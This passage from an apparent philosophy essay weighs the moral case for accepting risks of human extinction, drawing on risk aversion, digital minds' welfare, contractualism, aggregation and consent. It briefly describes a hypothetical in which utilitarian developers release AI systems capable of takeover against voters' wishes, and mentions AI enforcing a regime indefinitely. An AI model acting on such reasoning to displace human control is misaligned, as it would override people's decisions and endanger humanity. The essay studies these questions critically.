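| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so a risk-neutral utilitarian wants humanity to survive. On these figures, a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 adds about a billion happy years in expectation. For the risk-averse planner, however, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. Survival as a whole then has negative value, so the same donation makes things worse. Such a planner would do better to support Pettigrew's imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. In his model, survival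 has negative value once *k* exceeds about 1.4.

Pettigrew argues that this is a problem for risk-neutral people too, not only for the risk-averse. He gives the case of eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are too risk-averse to go on. He thinks she should turn back. In his view, when a choice might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. If they are, even a bold utilitarian should choose cautiously on their behalf, and perhaps support the Quiet End Foundation.

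Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude from this. In the version he published in 2024, he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

### How well the argument holds up

Pettigrew finds that his result holds despite large changes in the probability of extinction and in how much a donation can alter it. The result is much more sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. With a *k* of 1.5, the conclusion reverses if that probability is one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such a number to within a factor of three.

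In the comments on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, the online version of Pettigrew's paper, one reader suggested that the miserable future might be thousands or millions of times less likely than he assumed. Pettigrew agreed that the result was fairly sensitive to this probability, but said that more risk-averse people would still favour extinction at lower probabilities. In his model, however, if the miserable future were a thousand times less likely, only people with a *k* above about 450 would favour extinction, because the middling future is good enough to make survival worthwhile for anyone less cautious. A birdwatcher that cautious would give up a 99 per cent chance of seeing 100 species for the certainty of seeing two.

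The same reader thought that ordinary people would call it insane to destroy the world over a one-in-ten-million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. Pettigrew replied that expected utility has equally strange implications, such as preferring a tiny increase in the chance of a billion-year future to saving a million lives now. That is fair, but the reader pointed out that Buchak's theory appeals to people because it fits their intuitions about risk, so a result that almost everyone finds crazy counts more against it than against expected utility.

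Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we have any duty to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. They think the climbing case is more naturally about exposing people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who consents, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

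Deference becomes harder still when our choices decide who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later who will certainly be fairly content. The first child would grow up cautious, and the second would grow up to love risk. If we defer to the risk attitude of the child who will exist, either choice turns out to be wrong.

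Mogensen finds a related problem in the way Pettigrew combines people's interests. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare first, then applies a shared attitude to risk to the total. Mogensen argues that to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own attitude before adding up the results. But his method cannot be applied to a choice between survival and extinction, because most of the people concerned would exist in only some outcomes and so have no prospects across all of them.

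These objections mostly affect the claim that everyone should choose cautiously. Pettigrew's first argument still applies to someone who is risk-averse themselves. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh advise such a person to work directly against whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that turns miserable futures into happy ones is better than the one that turns them into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that people are unlikely to die out voluntarily, so hastening extinction would in practice mean something like war, engineered pathogens or reckless AI development, any of which could leave survivors in the kind of future the planner most wanted to avoid.

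I think this is the strongest practical reply, but it depends on what people can do. If painless extinction were an option and nothing else could reduce the risk of misery, a sufficiently risk-averse total utilitarian would still choose it.

### Trading survival against quality

Pettigrew's four futures leave out most of the possibilities between wonderful and terrible. Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this makes sense only if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If the value of possible futures varies continuously between those extremes, making civilisation somewhat better if it survives could be worth as much as making its survival more likely.

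Forethought gives an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's rule favours the government, but a planner who adds up value would refuse it unless the risk of extinction without it were at least 5 per cent.

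A defender of Bostrom's rule could say that a poor start won't matter, because any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments in case they were persuasive. Rival groups might also divide up space, and some would use their share much better than others. Early mistakes might also persist, because a regime could have AI systems enforce its constitution, and they could copy themselves and check the copies against the original indefinitely.

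The result in this example also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which is assumed. Someone who thinks the free future would be twice as good as the authoritarian one should accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to keep it. Basing a real decision on such a judgement would be dangerous, because people tend to overrate the futures their own side would build.

Forethought doesn't recommend large gambles with extinction. It suggests safer ways to improve the future, such as delaying AGI to allow more time for deliberation, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and spreading power among several countries and companies. If these can secure most of the gain, the total view gives no reason to risk extinction for it.

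### Whose welfare goes into the sum

So far the sum has included only human welfare. Utilitarians have no reason to stop there, because on their view pleasure and suffering matter equally whoever feels them. If AI systems could be conscious, their welfare would count too. Let V_A be the value of the future that AIs would have after human extinction. The total view then accepts a gamble if

(1 − x) × V₁ + x × V_A > V₀

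If both V₁ and V_A are larger than V₀, the planner should accept any risk, including certain extinction. If the AIs feel nothing, V_A is zero and the original rule applies. If they suffer, V_A is negative and the planner should be more cautious than under that rule.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons to think that V_A could be very large. Software is quick to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They might need far less energy, and could run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into a single year. They might also feel much greater pleasure. Evolution gave us agonies more intense than our joys, perhaps because a human can lose every chance of having children in a few seconds, for example by staying in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Engineers could design minds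 without that imbalance. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that turns resources into welfare with superhuman efficiency a "super-beneficiary".

They say plainly that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies we should give them everything and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful to them. On a person-affecting view, we may have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and creating them may even be wrong if they would harm people alive now. But once they exist, their interests count too.

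*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls this reasoning a threat to humanity. It argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, and that some might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. It describes a hypothetical case in which voters decide to keep humans in control of society, and utilitarian developers, who see this as a permanent loss of AI welfare, release systems capable of taking over.

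The best utilitarian answer is that humans and AIs can both do extremely well. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans the rest. The last option is about 99.99 per cent as good as possible on the total view. It may be over 90 per cent as good as possible for humans, because 0.01 per cent of that future wealth would still be far more than people have today. Even a utilitarian with no special concern for humans should therefore hesitate to take the remaining 0.01 per cent from them. Taking it would add one part in 10,000 to the total, and that gain would be cancelled if the resulting conflict raised the chance of losing everything by 0.01 percentage points.

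AI Frontiers replies that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. I think this is right about utilitarian theory. If guaranteeing human survival meant giving up a future a thousand times as good, simply adding up welfare would favour accepting a 99.9 per cent risk of human extinction. Shulman and Bostrom don't endorse simply adding up welfare, however. They warn that respecting digital minds naively could be disastrous for humanity, and they defend the compromise partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality. They also admit that the hard part is making it last when the AIs outnumber and outpace the people it protects.

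Rejecting utilitarianism wouldn't remove the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a fast-growing population of digital minds could exhaust the budget for a basic income if they had an equal claim to it, and could outvote humans on everything if they had equal votes. Eigenism, the alternative proposed in AI Frontiers, weights each individual's welfare by how closely connected we are to them, so that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. That would protect humans from distant AIs that nobody knows. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may form closer ties with the AIs they live and work with than with human strangers on the other side of the world.

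## Weighing each person's claim separately

On the total view, it doesn't matter who receives a given amount of welfare, so enough blissful AIs could outweigh every human being. John Rawls thought this indifference was utilitarianism's basic mistake. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarians treat everybody's lives as stages of a single life, and so reason about society the way a sensible person reasons about accepting a painful year for the sake of better ones later. But that person gets to enjoy the better years, whereas people who are made to suffer so that others can prosper get nothing back. Thomas Nagel had made a similar complaint in 1970, and in 1974 Robert Nozick added that there are only different people, each with one life, and no further being called society that makes sacrifices for its own good. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

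Weighing each person's claim separately matters for Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. The patient who may die in surgery is the same person who may recover. A launch date affects many people, and the same date may be prudent for an 80-year-old who can't wait for the risk to fall but reckless for a 20-year-old who can.

### How far claims can be added up

Suppose that a supply of medicine can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. In 1977, John Taurek wrote that he would toss a coin, because none of the five has more to lose than the one, and nobody suffers five deaths. Most people think we should save the five, and many philosophers who care about the separateness of persons have looked for a less drastic way to respect it.

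Nagel suggested comparing people in pairs and choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to whoever has the most reason to object. T. M. Scanlon made a similar comparison central to contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, a person can reject a principle because of what it would do to them, but can't strengthen the objection by pointing out how many others share it.

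Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows the appeal of this approach with the example of a driverless train about to hit an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make all the passengers slightly late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. Yet if small delays add up, enough of them would be a greater harm than one death. Curran allows that letting the train hit the man might then produce the better outcome, but thinks it would still be wrong, because nobody suffers all the delays and weighing their total against his life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

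Considering only the strongest claim also has a problem, because it implies that we should save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis. Limited aggregation avoids this by letting claims add up when they are similar enough in strength. In an example from Heikkinen's *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022), ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can. Heikkinen reports that such views have considerable support among philosophers, though they face severe problems when choices are risky or repeated.

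A defender of limited aggregation has to say which claims are similar enough. Curran uses a test drawn from Alex Voorhoeve's work. A smaller harm can count against a greater one only if you may let a stranger suffer the greater harm to avoid suffering the smaller one yourself. You may refuse to give up both your legs to save a stranger's life, so the loss of legs can count against a death, but headaches never can, because you may not let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache.

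### Before and after the outcome is known

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a gamble by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to them. Suppose a launch has a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and everyone alive has 40 years left without it or 1,400 if it succeeds. Each person can then expect 700 years from the launch. Ex ante, nobody has a complaint against launching now rather than never, while never launching would deprive each of them of 660 expected years. The highest acceptable risk on this view is 97 per cent, the same as when Bostrom added up life-years.

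*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante approach, which its subtitle describes as a way to "count the numbers without aggregating". Suppose an accident will trap ten miners in one tunnel and one in another, and rescuers can reach only one tunnel. None of the eleven knows which tunnel they will be in. A rule of saving the larger group gives each miner a ten in eleven chance of rescue. Every miner therefore has a personal reason to prefer that rule, so we can justify saving the ten without adding their claims together.

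Judged *ex post*, by its outcome, a failed launch gives everyone the strongest possible complaint against launching, because somebody's decision killed them. But this complaint may not be stronger than the complaint against refusing. Each person loses 40 years of life if a launch fails, and 1,360 if a launch that would have succeeded is refused. A contractualist who compared only these losses, and ignored how likely each was, would launch even at a 99 per cent risk of failure. To give priority to the people who die in a failed launch, we have to add that killing someone is much harder to justify than failing to lengthen their life. Many contractualists accept that distinction, but it is separate from whether we add up claims.

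Ignoring probabilities also makes everyday risks hard to justify. Roads, aircraft and vaccines all eventually kill someone, and a victim's complaint is always stronger than any one user's interest in convenience. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents this as a dilemma. If contractualists allow objections based on actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. The advice is the same when everyone has the same amount at stake, as in Bostrom's main models.

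Curran's version of the ex post approach discounts each complaint by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. If eight billion people take a vaccine that kills one in a million, about 8,000 of them will almost certainly die, so each victim's complaint keeps nearly its full strength. If the same eight billion people face a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, there will almost certainly be no victims, so each complaint shrinks to a millionth of its strength. An ex post contractualist of this kind would therefore be more lenient towards the extinction risk than towards the vaccine, although many people would consider the extinction risk worse.

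Compensation often helps justify everyday risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why we owe anything to the people a risky practice eventually harms, because their prospects already justified the risk to them. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Anyone who thinks victims deserve compensation therefore has a reason to treat this risk more strictly than one whose victims could be compensated afterward, or to insist that people be compensated in advance for bearing it.

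### People who may never exist

Contractualism also limits the reasons extinction could be wrong. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people already alive, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On this view, if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody minded, no one would have grounds to object.

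In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to both Finneron-Burns and Frick. They dispute the assumption that people who might never exist have no claims on us, arguing that such people could have a claim to exist. If they are right, the strength of that claim still depends on how we identify the person who holds it.

Curran explains that an ex ante assessment follows a particular individual, who is the same person whatever happens. A couple could conceive more than 70 trillion genetically different children, so if they have one child, each possible child has almost no chance of being born. Lowering the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would give each possible child about four millionths of a second of expected life. An ex post assessment can instead follow whoever fits a description, such as the first child born in 2100. The same reduction in risk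 gives whoever fits that description a tenth of a life, or eight years.

Even this stronger claim makes little difference if we compare claims one at a time. Suppose that the first child born in 2100 will live for 80 years unless humanity dies out, and that people alive now have 40 years left, or 1,400 after a successful launch. At a risk of *x*, the child loses 80*x* expected years if we launch, and each living person loses 1,400(1 − *x*) − 40 if we don't. The two losses are equal when *x* is 92 per cent, so recognising possible people's claims lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 92 per cent. If we instead added up the claims of 10¹⁷ such people, the acceptable risk would fall to about one in 700,000.

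People who will certainly exist in the future have claims that are easier to recognise, but Curran argues that these are usually too weak to support longtermism. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to five in ten million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But each citizen's gain in safety is tiny compared with what each patient gains from treatment. Even judged ex post, the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients if he accepts either strict one-by-one comparison or limited aggregation. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she similarly calls contractualism largely incompatible with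 longtermism.

Her test for comparable claims supports this verdict. If a child is choking across a fairly dangerous road, a passer-by must cross to help, despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Tiny risks of death therefore don't count against near-certain death. Francis (2024) disagrees in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, arguing that someone who accepts limited aggregation should sometimes prevent a small risk to a very large number of people.

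Whoever is right about tiny risks, Curran's argument works much better for Arthur than for someone deciding whether to launch superintelligence. She says the size of the reduction in risk matters, not the original size of the risk. A donation may lower the risk by less than one in a million, but in the earlier example a 50-year wait lowered it by ten percentage points. Nobody has to accept a one-in-ten chance of death to save a stranger, so by her test a claim against such a risk can count against a claim to be saved from certain death.

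If so, the number of people on each side matters again. In that example, each living person lost 730 expected years by waiting, and each future person gained eight. Strict one-by-one comparison favours building now, however many future people there are. Under limited aggregation, if future people have claims and those claims are comparable to living people's, about 91 future people outweigh one living person. The break-even number is then 730 billion, the same as on the total view. A small change in what counts as comparable can therefore move someone from disregarding future people to giving them priority.

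Heikkinen finds a similar conflict in cases without risk. In his example, Lisa has $1 million from a will and can either save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over several centuries. Adding up benefits may favour the foundation, while limited aggregation favours saving the life. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that ordinary moral constraints can be overridden when the stakes for the long-run future are high enough, just as it is permissible to lie to save ten people from a murderer. Heikkinen traces the disagreement to how the stakes are judged, since those in Lisa's choice look high only to someone who has already added up the minor ailments. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue against their critics' view of aggregation than to try to accommodate it.

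### The old and the young

People alive now already want different things, so claims conflict even without counting possible people. Replacing the average of 40 years in Bostrom's timing formula with other figures shows how large the differences are. The table assumes a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

| Expected years left | Best wait if the yearly chance of dying stays constant | Risk at that launch | Best wait if the chance of dying doubles every eight years |
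|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 50% | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% | 18.9 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% | 28.8 years |

The second column keeps Bostrom's constant yearly chance of dying. In reality, an adult's chance of dying starts lower and doubles roughly every eight years. A person with the same nine expected years would have about a 6 per cent chance of dying this year rather than 11, so a short wait is worthwhile even for them. The correction matters more for the young, who are very unlikely to die in the next two decades. It increases the disagreement between the first and last rows from about 13 years to more than 26.

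Older and younger people would each lose many expected years of life if humanity launched on the other group's ideal date. With constant mortality, launching today gives everyone 700 expected years. Waiting 12.7 years would raise this to 996 for someone with 60 years left, but lower it to 303 for someone with nine. To minimise the largest loss anyone faces relative to their own best date, humanity should launch after about 4.3 years, when the risk is 32 per cent. The older and the younger person would then each lose about 103 expected years.

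That compromise stays the same however many people are on each side. Adding up everyone's expected years instead gives a wait of about three and a half years if the two groups are equally large, and about 11 years if there are ten younger people for every older one. A contractualist may see it as a strength of their view that the old stay protected when outnumbered. The younger majority could reply that each of them also has only one life, and that a 32 per cent chance of losing it is a lot to accept for the sake of somebody else's claim.

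### The rich and the poor

People also differ in how good their lives are now. In Jones's model, the rich have more to lose from extinction than the poor, who have more reason to gamble. In the earlier example in which half of humanity consumed a tenth as much as the average American, a planner who added up everyone's welfare ran the AI for a year and a half, at a 3 per cent risk of extinction. A planner who instead minimised the largest individual loss of welfare would run it for about three and a half years, accepting a higher risk of 7 per cent.

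We can't use Jones's figures to work out how much risk very poor people would accept. At a utility curvature of 2, his formula gives a negative value to any life on less than a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that such people would accept any gamble, because even death would be an improvement. But billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones notes, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, that there are reasons the value of a year of life might not fall below one year's consumption. In his formula, it does so for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

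The poor have a reason to gamble only if they would share in the benefits. Bostrom mentions that people in the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but does not analyse this in his paper. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and success would raise that to 1,400 for one billionaire and change nothing for anybody else. Minimising the largest individual loss would permit a 94 per cent risk of extinction, because the billionaire would lose more expected years from refusing than any other person would lose from launching. Adding up everyone's years would permit a risk of only about one in 240 million.

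A rule meant to protect individuals from being outweighed by the many can therefore let one person's claim prevail over everyone else's. Limited aggregation handles this case better. A person's claim not to die early is surely serious enough to count against someone else's claim to live for an extra millennium, and eight billion people's claims not to die early easily outweigh that one claim. A contractualist could also reject measuring claims in years, and treat losing an ordinary lifespan as worse than missing out on an extraordinary one.

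### Who counts as worse off

A prioritarian can add up welfare while giving more weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, whose members might prefer to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much narrower if we compare the average number of years people have left, but the poor still have fewer.

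To apply this argument to age, we must decide whether an old person is worse off than a young one. Bostrom considers four ways to judge.

| What makes someone better off | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mainly people around 80, if medicine keeps improving | Earlier |
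| Having reached about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

Which group gets priority can matter as much as whether any group does. In a case where half the people have nine years left, half have 60, and mortality is constant, the best wait is about three and a half years if neither group gets priority. It falls to less than two years if the older group's expected years count double, and rises to more than six if the younger group's do.

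Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less time so far. Bostrom thinks the third measure explains this better, because both patients would die at 30 without the medicine.

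But the third measure supports an early launch only if we accept Bostrom's forecast that medical progress will continue to lengthen the lives of the young. If death rates stay as they are, older people have longer expected lives in total, because they have already survived the dangers of earlier ages. An 80-year-old with nine years left can expect to reach 89, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left can expect to reach only 80. The young are then worse off, and the best launch date is later. In rich countries, Bostrom's forecast reverses this result. But the same medical progress would give people a better alternative to superintelligence, so they would lose less by waiting. For poor countries, where many infants die, he says it isn't obvious how the effects add up.

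He also considers a breakthrough in life extension that arrives without AGI. People who die just before it would be far worse off than those who live to benefit. Someone who gives priority to shorter lives would have an extra reason to launch AGI early enough to save them, even though the breakthrough would give everyone else a reason to wait.

The full-cup view has the largest effect. If only years before 70 have value, and a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the next 50 years without superintelligence and 49 with it, their acceptable risk is 1 − 47/49, or 4 per cent. An 80-year-old has nothing to gain or lose, so almost all the serious claims belong to the young. Bostrom points out that a better quality of life before 70 would still have value, which would raise the 4 per cent figure.

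He replied earlier that people undervalue old age because they associate it with illness and loneliness. This is a good answer to the claim that later years have no value for the person who lives them. A healthy 90-year-old with friends and plans has much the same reasons to want another year as anyone else. He adds that, in the study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated how much the patients valued their remaining time. Patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time for better health. The survivors may not be typical, but their answers count against the idea that life after 70 is worth little.

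The reply is weaker against a view about fairness. Suppose one dose of medicine could give 20 healthy years to either a 30-year-old or a 90-year-old, who would enjoy them equally. Many people would give it to the 30-year-old, even with the illnesses of old age removed from the example. Medical ethicists call this the "fair innings" view, and Bostrom distinguishes it from the full-cup view. He notes that a fair innings would presumably grow if it became normal to live to 500. Until then, only the 90-year-old has had a normal lifespan. So someone can agree that every extra year is valuable and still think young people have the stronger claim not to lose the lives they already expect.

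### Consent

A surgeon needs a patient's permission even when an operation is clearly in the patient's interest. The patient may refuse because of religious belief, fear or a wish to spend their last months at home. If the surgeon operates anyway and succeeds, the patient lives longer but still has a serious complaint. Similarly, even if a launch would improve everyone's prospects, it doesn't follow that anyone may carry it out without asking them. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient based on a guess about what the patient would want, but that exception doesn't cover a launch, because most people are able to answer for themselves.

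However, humanity can't refuse the way a patient can, because each patient's decision applies only to that patient. A single launch exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would never use the longer life it offers. A ban also applies to everyone, including people who will soon die without the technology. Either way, some people will be subject to a decision they opposed.

How much risk a group accepts in such conflicts depends on the voting rule. Among the eight people in our first example, seven would accept a risk of up to 55 per cent and the youngest would accept up to 20 per cent. If they vote according to their own expected years, a majority will approve any risk below 55 per cent. Requiring a three-quarters majority wouldn't protect the youngest, since seven of the eight are in favour. If everyone has a veto, the acceptable risk falls to 20 per cent, the highest at which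 nobody expects to be worse off than without the technology. A religious objector among them could use the veto to reduce it to zero.

In a population of eight billion, somebody will always object, so giving everyone a veto on launching amounts to a permanent ban. A unanimity rule also needs a default for when people disagree. If everyone had to agree before humanity could give up the technology, a single supporter could force a launch. We could defend not launching as the default because a launch may kill people, while holding back only leaves them exposed to age and disease. This defence again relies on the distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which is little comfort to someone with nine years left, who will die soon if the veto succeeds.

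If people voted on when to launch, the date preferred by the median voter would beat any alternative, because under the timing formula each person has one best date and likes other dates less the further they are from it. If a third of voters have nine years left, a third have 40 and a third have 60, the winning date is 9.4 years away. Each person in the oldest group would then lose about 290 expected years compared with launching today. Children have the most years to lose from an early launch, but they can't vote, which moves the result towards what older people want.

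Some of this conflict would disappear if people could seek longer lives without endangering everyone else. Volunteers in a trial of a risky anti-ageing treatment risk only their own lives, and each can refuse. If such treatments worked without superintelligence, the old would have much less reason to object to waiting for it, and the young would not have to risk their lives to save the old.

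## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

In Bostrom's models, only the expected share of humanity that dies matters, as he notes in footnote 21 of his 2026 paper. Two very different launches of superintelligence therefore get the same score. One has a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody and a 3 per cent chance of giving everybody 1,400 more years. The other is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors 1,400 more years. In both cases, the average person can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, compared with 40 if humanity never launches, so launching is better than never launching under the go-or-never model.

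One reader thought that this footnote undermined much of the paper. The reader argued that almost everyone would find the certain loss abhorrent, because it kills nearly 7.8 billion people so that 240 million can live longer. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the reader continued, the chance of extinction is even worse and so must also be abhorrent, because after the certain loss 240 million survivors could have children and carry on much of what we value. The reader made the same complaint about the timing models. In the simplest of them, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is 32 per cent, and a risk of that size counts the same as certainly killing 2.6 billion people.

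Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure is only the threshold for a launch to raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery also leaves people with radically unequal lives, even though their chances were equal.

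The point about killing is much weaker if nobody picks the victims. If the launch accidentally released a disease to which 3 per cent of people turned out to be immune, most of us would still be appalled. The point about inequality is harder to answer. The certain loss is so ugly partly because a few people gain enormously while everyone else dies, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. The gamble may still be worse, but we can't infer that it is horrible just because the certain loss is, since the two may be bad for different reasons.

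### Why a sum ignores who dies together

A theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why the two scores match. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by their own expected utility, that society ranks gambles by the expected value of some score, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Harsanyi proved that society's score must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, society's ranking depends on each person's own chances, but not on whether one person's death tends to coincide with another's.

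If a world has 100 people and each has a 1 per cent risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one, whether the risks are independent or shared. If they are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and less than a 2 per cent chance that more than three do. If the risk is shared, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. Someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either case, and if all 100 people are like that, Harsanyi's theorem implies that society is indifferent too.

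Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of his assumptions about society, or deny that people care only about their own survival.

### Fair chances and bunched deaths

The economist Peter Diamond criticized the theorem in 1967. Suppose one of the 100 people must die. We could name the victim now or draw lots. The number of deaths and Harsanyi's sum are the same either way if everyone has equal weight, but drawing lots seems better because it gives everyone a fair chance of surviving. Diamond concluded that society shouldn't rank gambles only by the expected value of their outcomes.

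His objection doesn't help us choose between separate and shared risks, since each person has the same 1 per cent risk in both. To prefer one, we have to care whether people die together. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, defined an aversion to catastrophe in 1980 and showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that this aversion conflicts with a preference for sharing risks equally.

Two people are enough to show the conflict. At first, one of them is certain to die and the other is safe, so there is always exactly one death. We then spread the risk evenly, so that each has a separate 50 per cent chance of dying. Now there is a 25 per cent chance of no deaths, a 50 per cent chance of one and a 25 per cent chance of two. If u(*n*) is the value of an outcome with *n* deaths, a planner who prefers the even risks must hold that

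0.25 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(1) + 0.25 × u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to

0.5 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(2) > u(1)

So the planner must also prefer a coin flip between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

Keeney's conflict depends on the two risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has a 50 per cent risk, but exactly one dies. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work out how much such links matter. If one person has a 50 per cent risk of death and another has 25 per cent, the chance that both die is 12.5 per cent when the risks are independent. Linking them can make it anything from zero to 25 per cent without changing either person's own risk. Bernard and colleagues find that the conflict holds as long as equalising the risks doesn't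 change the links between them too much. A policy can sometimes make risks both fairer and less catastrophic. With more than two people, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to tell whether a change makes catastrophe more likely.

Extinction from a single cause is the extreme case, in which the links are as strong as possible. One simple way to express aversion to catastrophe is to square the number of deaths, so that 100 deaths together count as 10,000. On that measure, the shared risk in our world of 100 people is about fifty times as bad as the separate risks.

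But this doesn't explain the reader's judgement about footnote 21. If we square the death toll, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is only 3 per cent worse than the certain death of 97 per cent, because so many people die together in both cases. Nor does it explain Parfit's view that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent. Squaring makes the second war 98 per cent as bad as the first, because a penalty that rises smoothly with the death toll gives no special weight to the deaths of the last survivors.

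It is also unclear how widespread this dislike is. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* with a separate 1/*N* risk of death for each person. The results suggested that most people preferred the certain death, as aversion to catastrophe implies. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews a wider range of studies and finds more evidence against such an aversion than for it. We can't infer much about extinction from either result, because someone can be indifferent to whether 100 deaths happen together and still care whether anyone is left.

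### Judging how people end up

In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) distinguish fairness in the risks people face from fairness in who dies. Extinction is perfectly fair in the second sense, because everyone dies. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer a risk that everyone dies together to separate risks for each person, while a planner who dislikes catastrophe has a reason to prefer the separate risks.

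The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed this approach most fully. In *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), he defends the focus on final outcomes against Diamond's objection. For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value of those levels. The level equals each person's well-being when everyone ends up equally well off, and falls below the average when they don't, by an amount that depends on how much the planner dislikes inequality.

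Suppose that each of the 100 people has 40 years left, that death leaves them with none, and that we measure inequality with square roots, as in the earlier prioritarian example. If one person dies, the average of the square roots is 0.99 × √40. Squaring this gives 39.2 years, so the outcome is as good as one in which everyone loses 0.8 years. A shared 1 per cent risk of death is equivalent to everyone losing only 0.4 years, because they all have the same number of years left whether they live or die.

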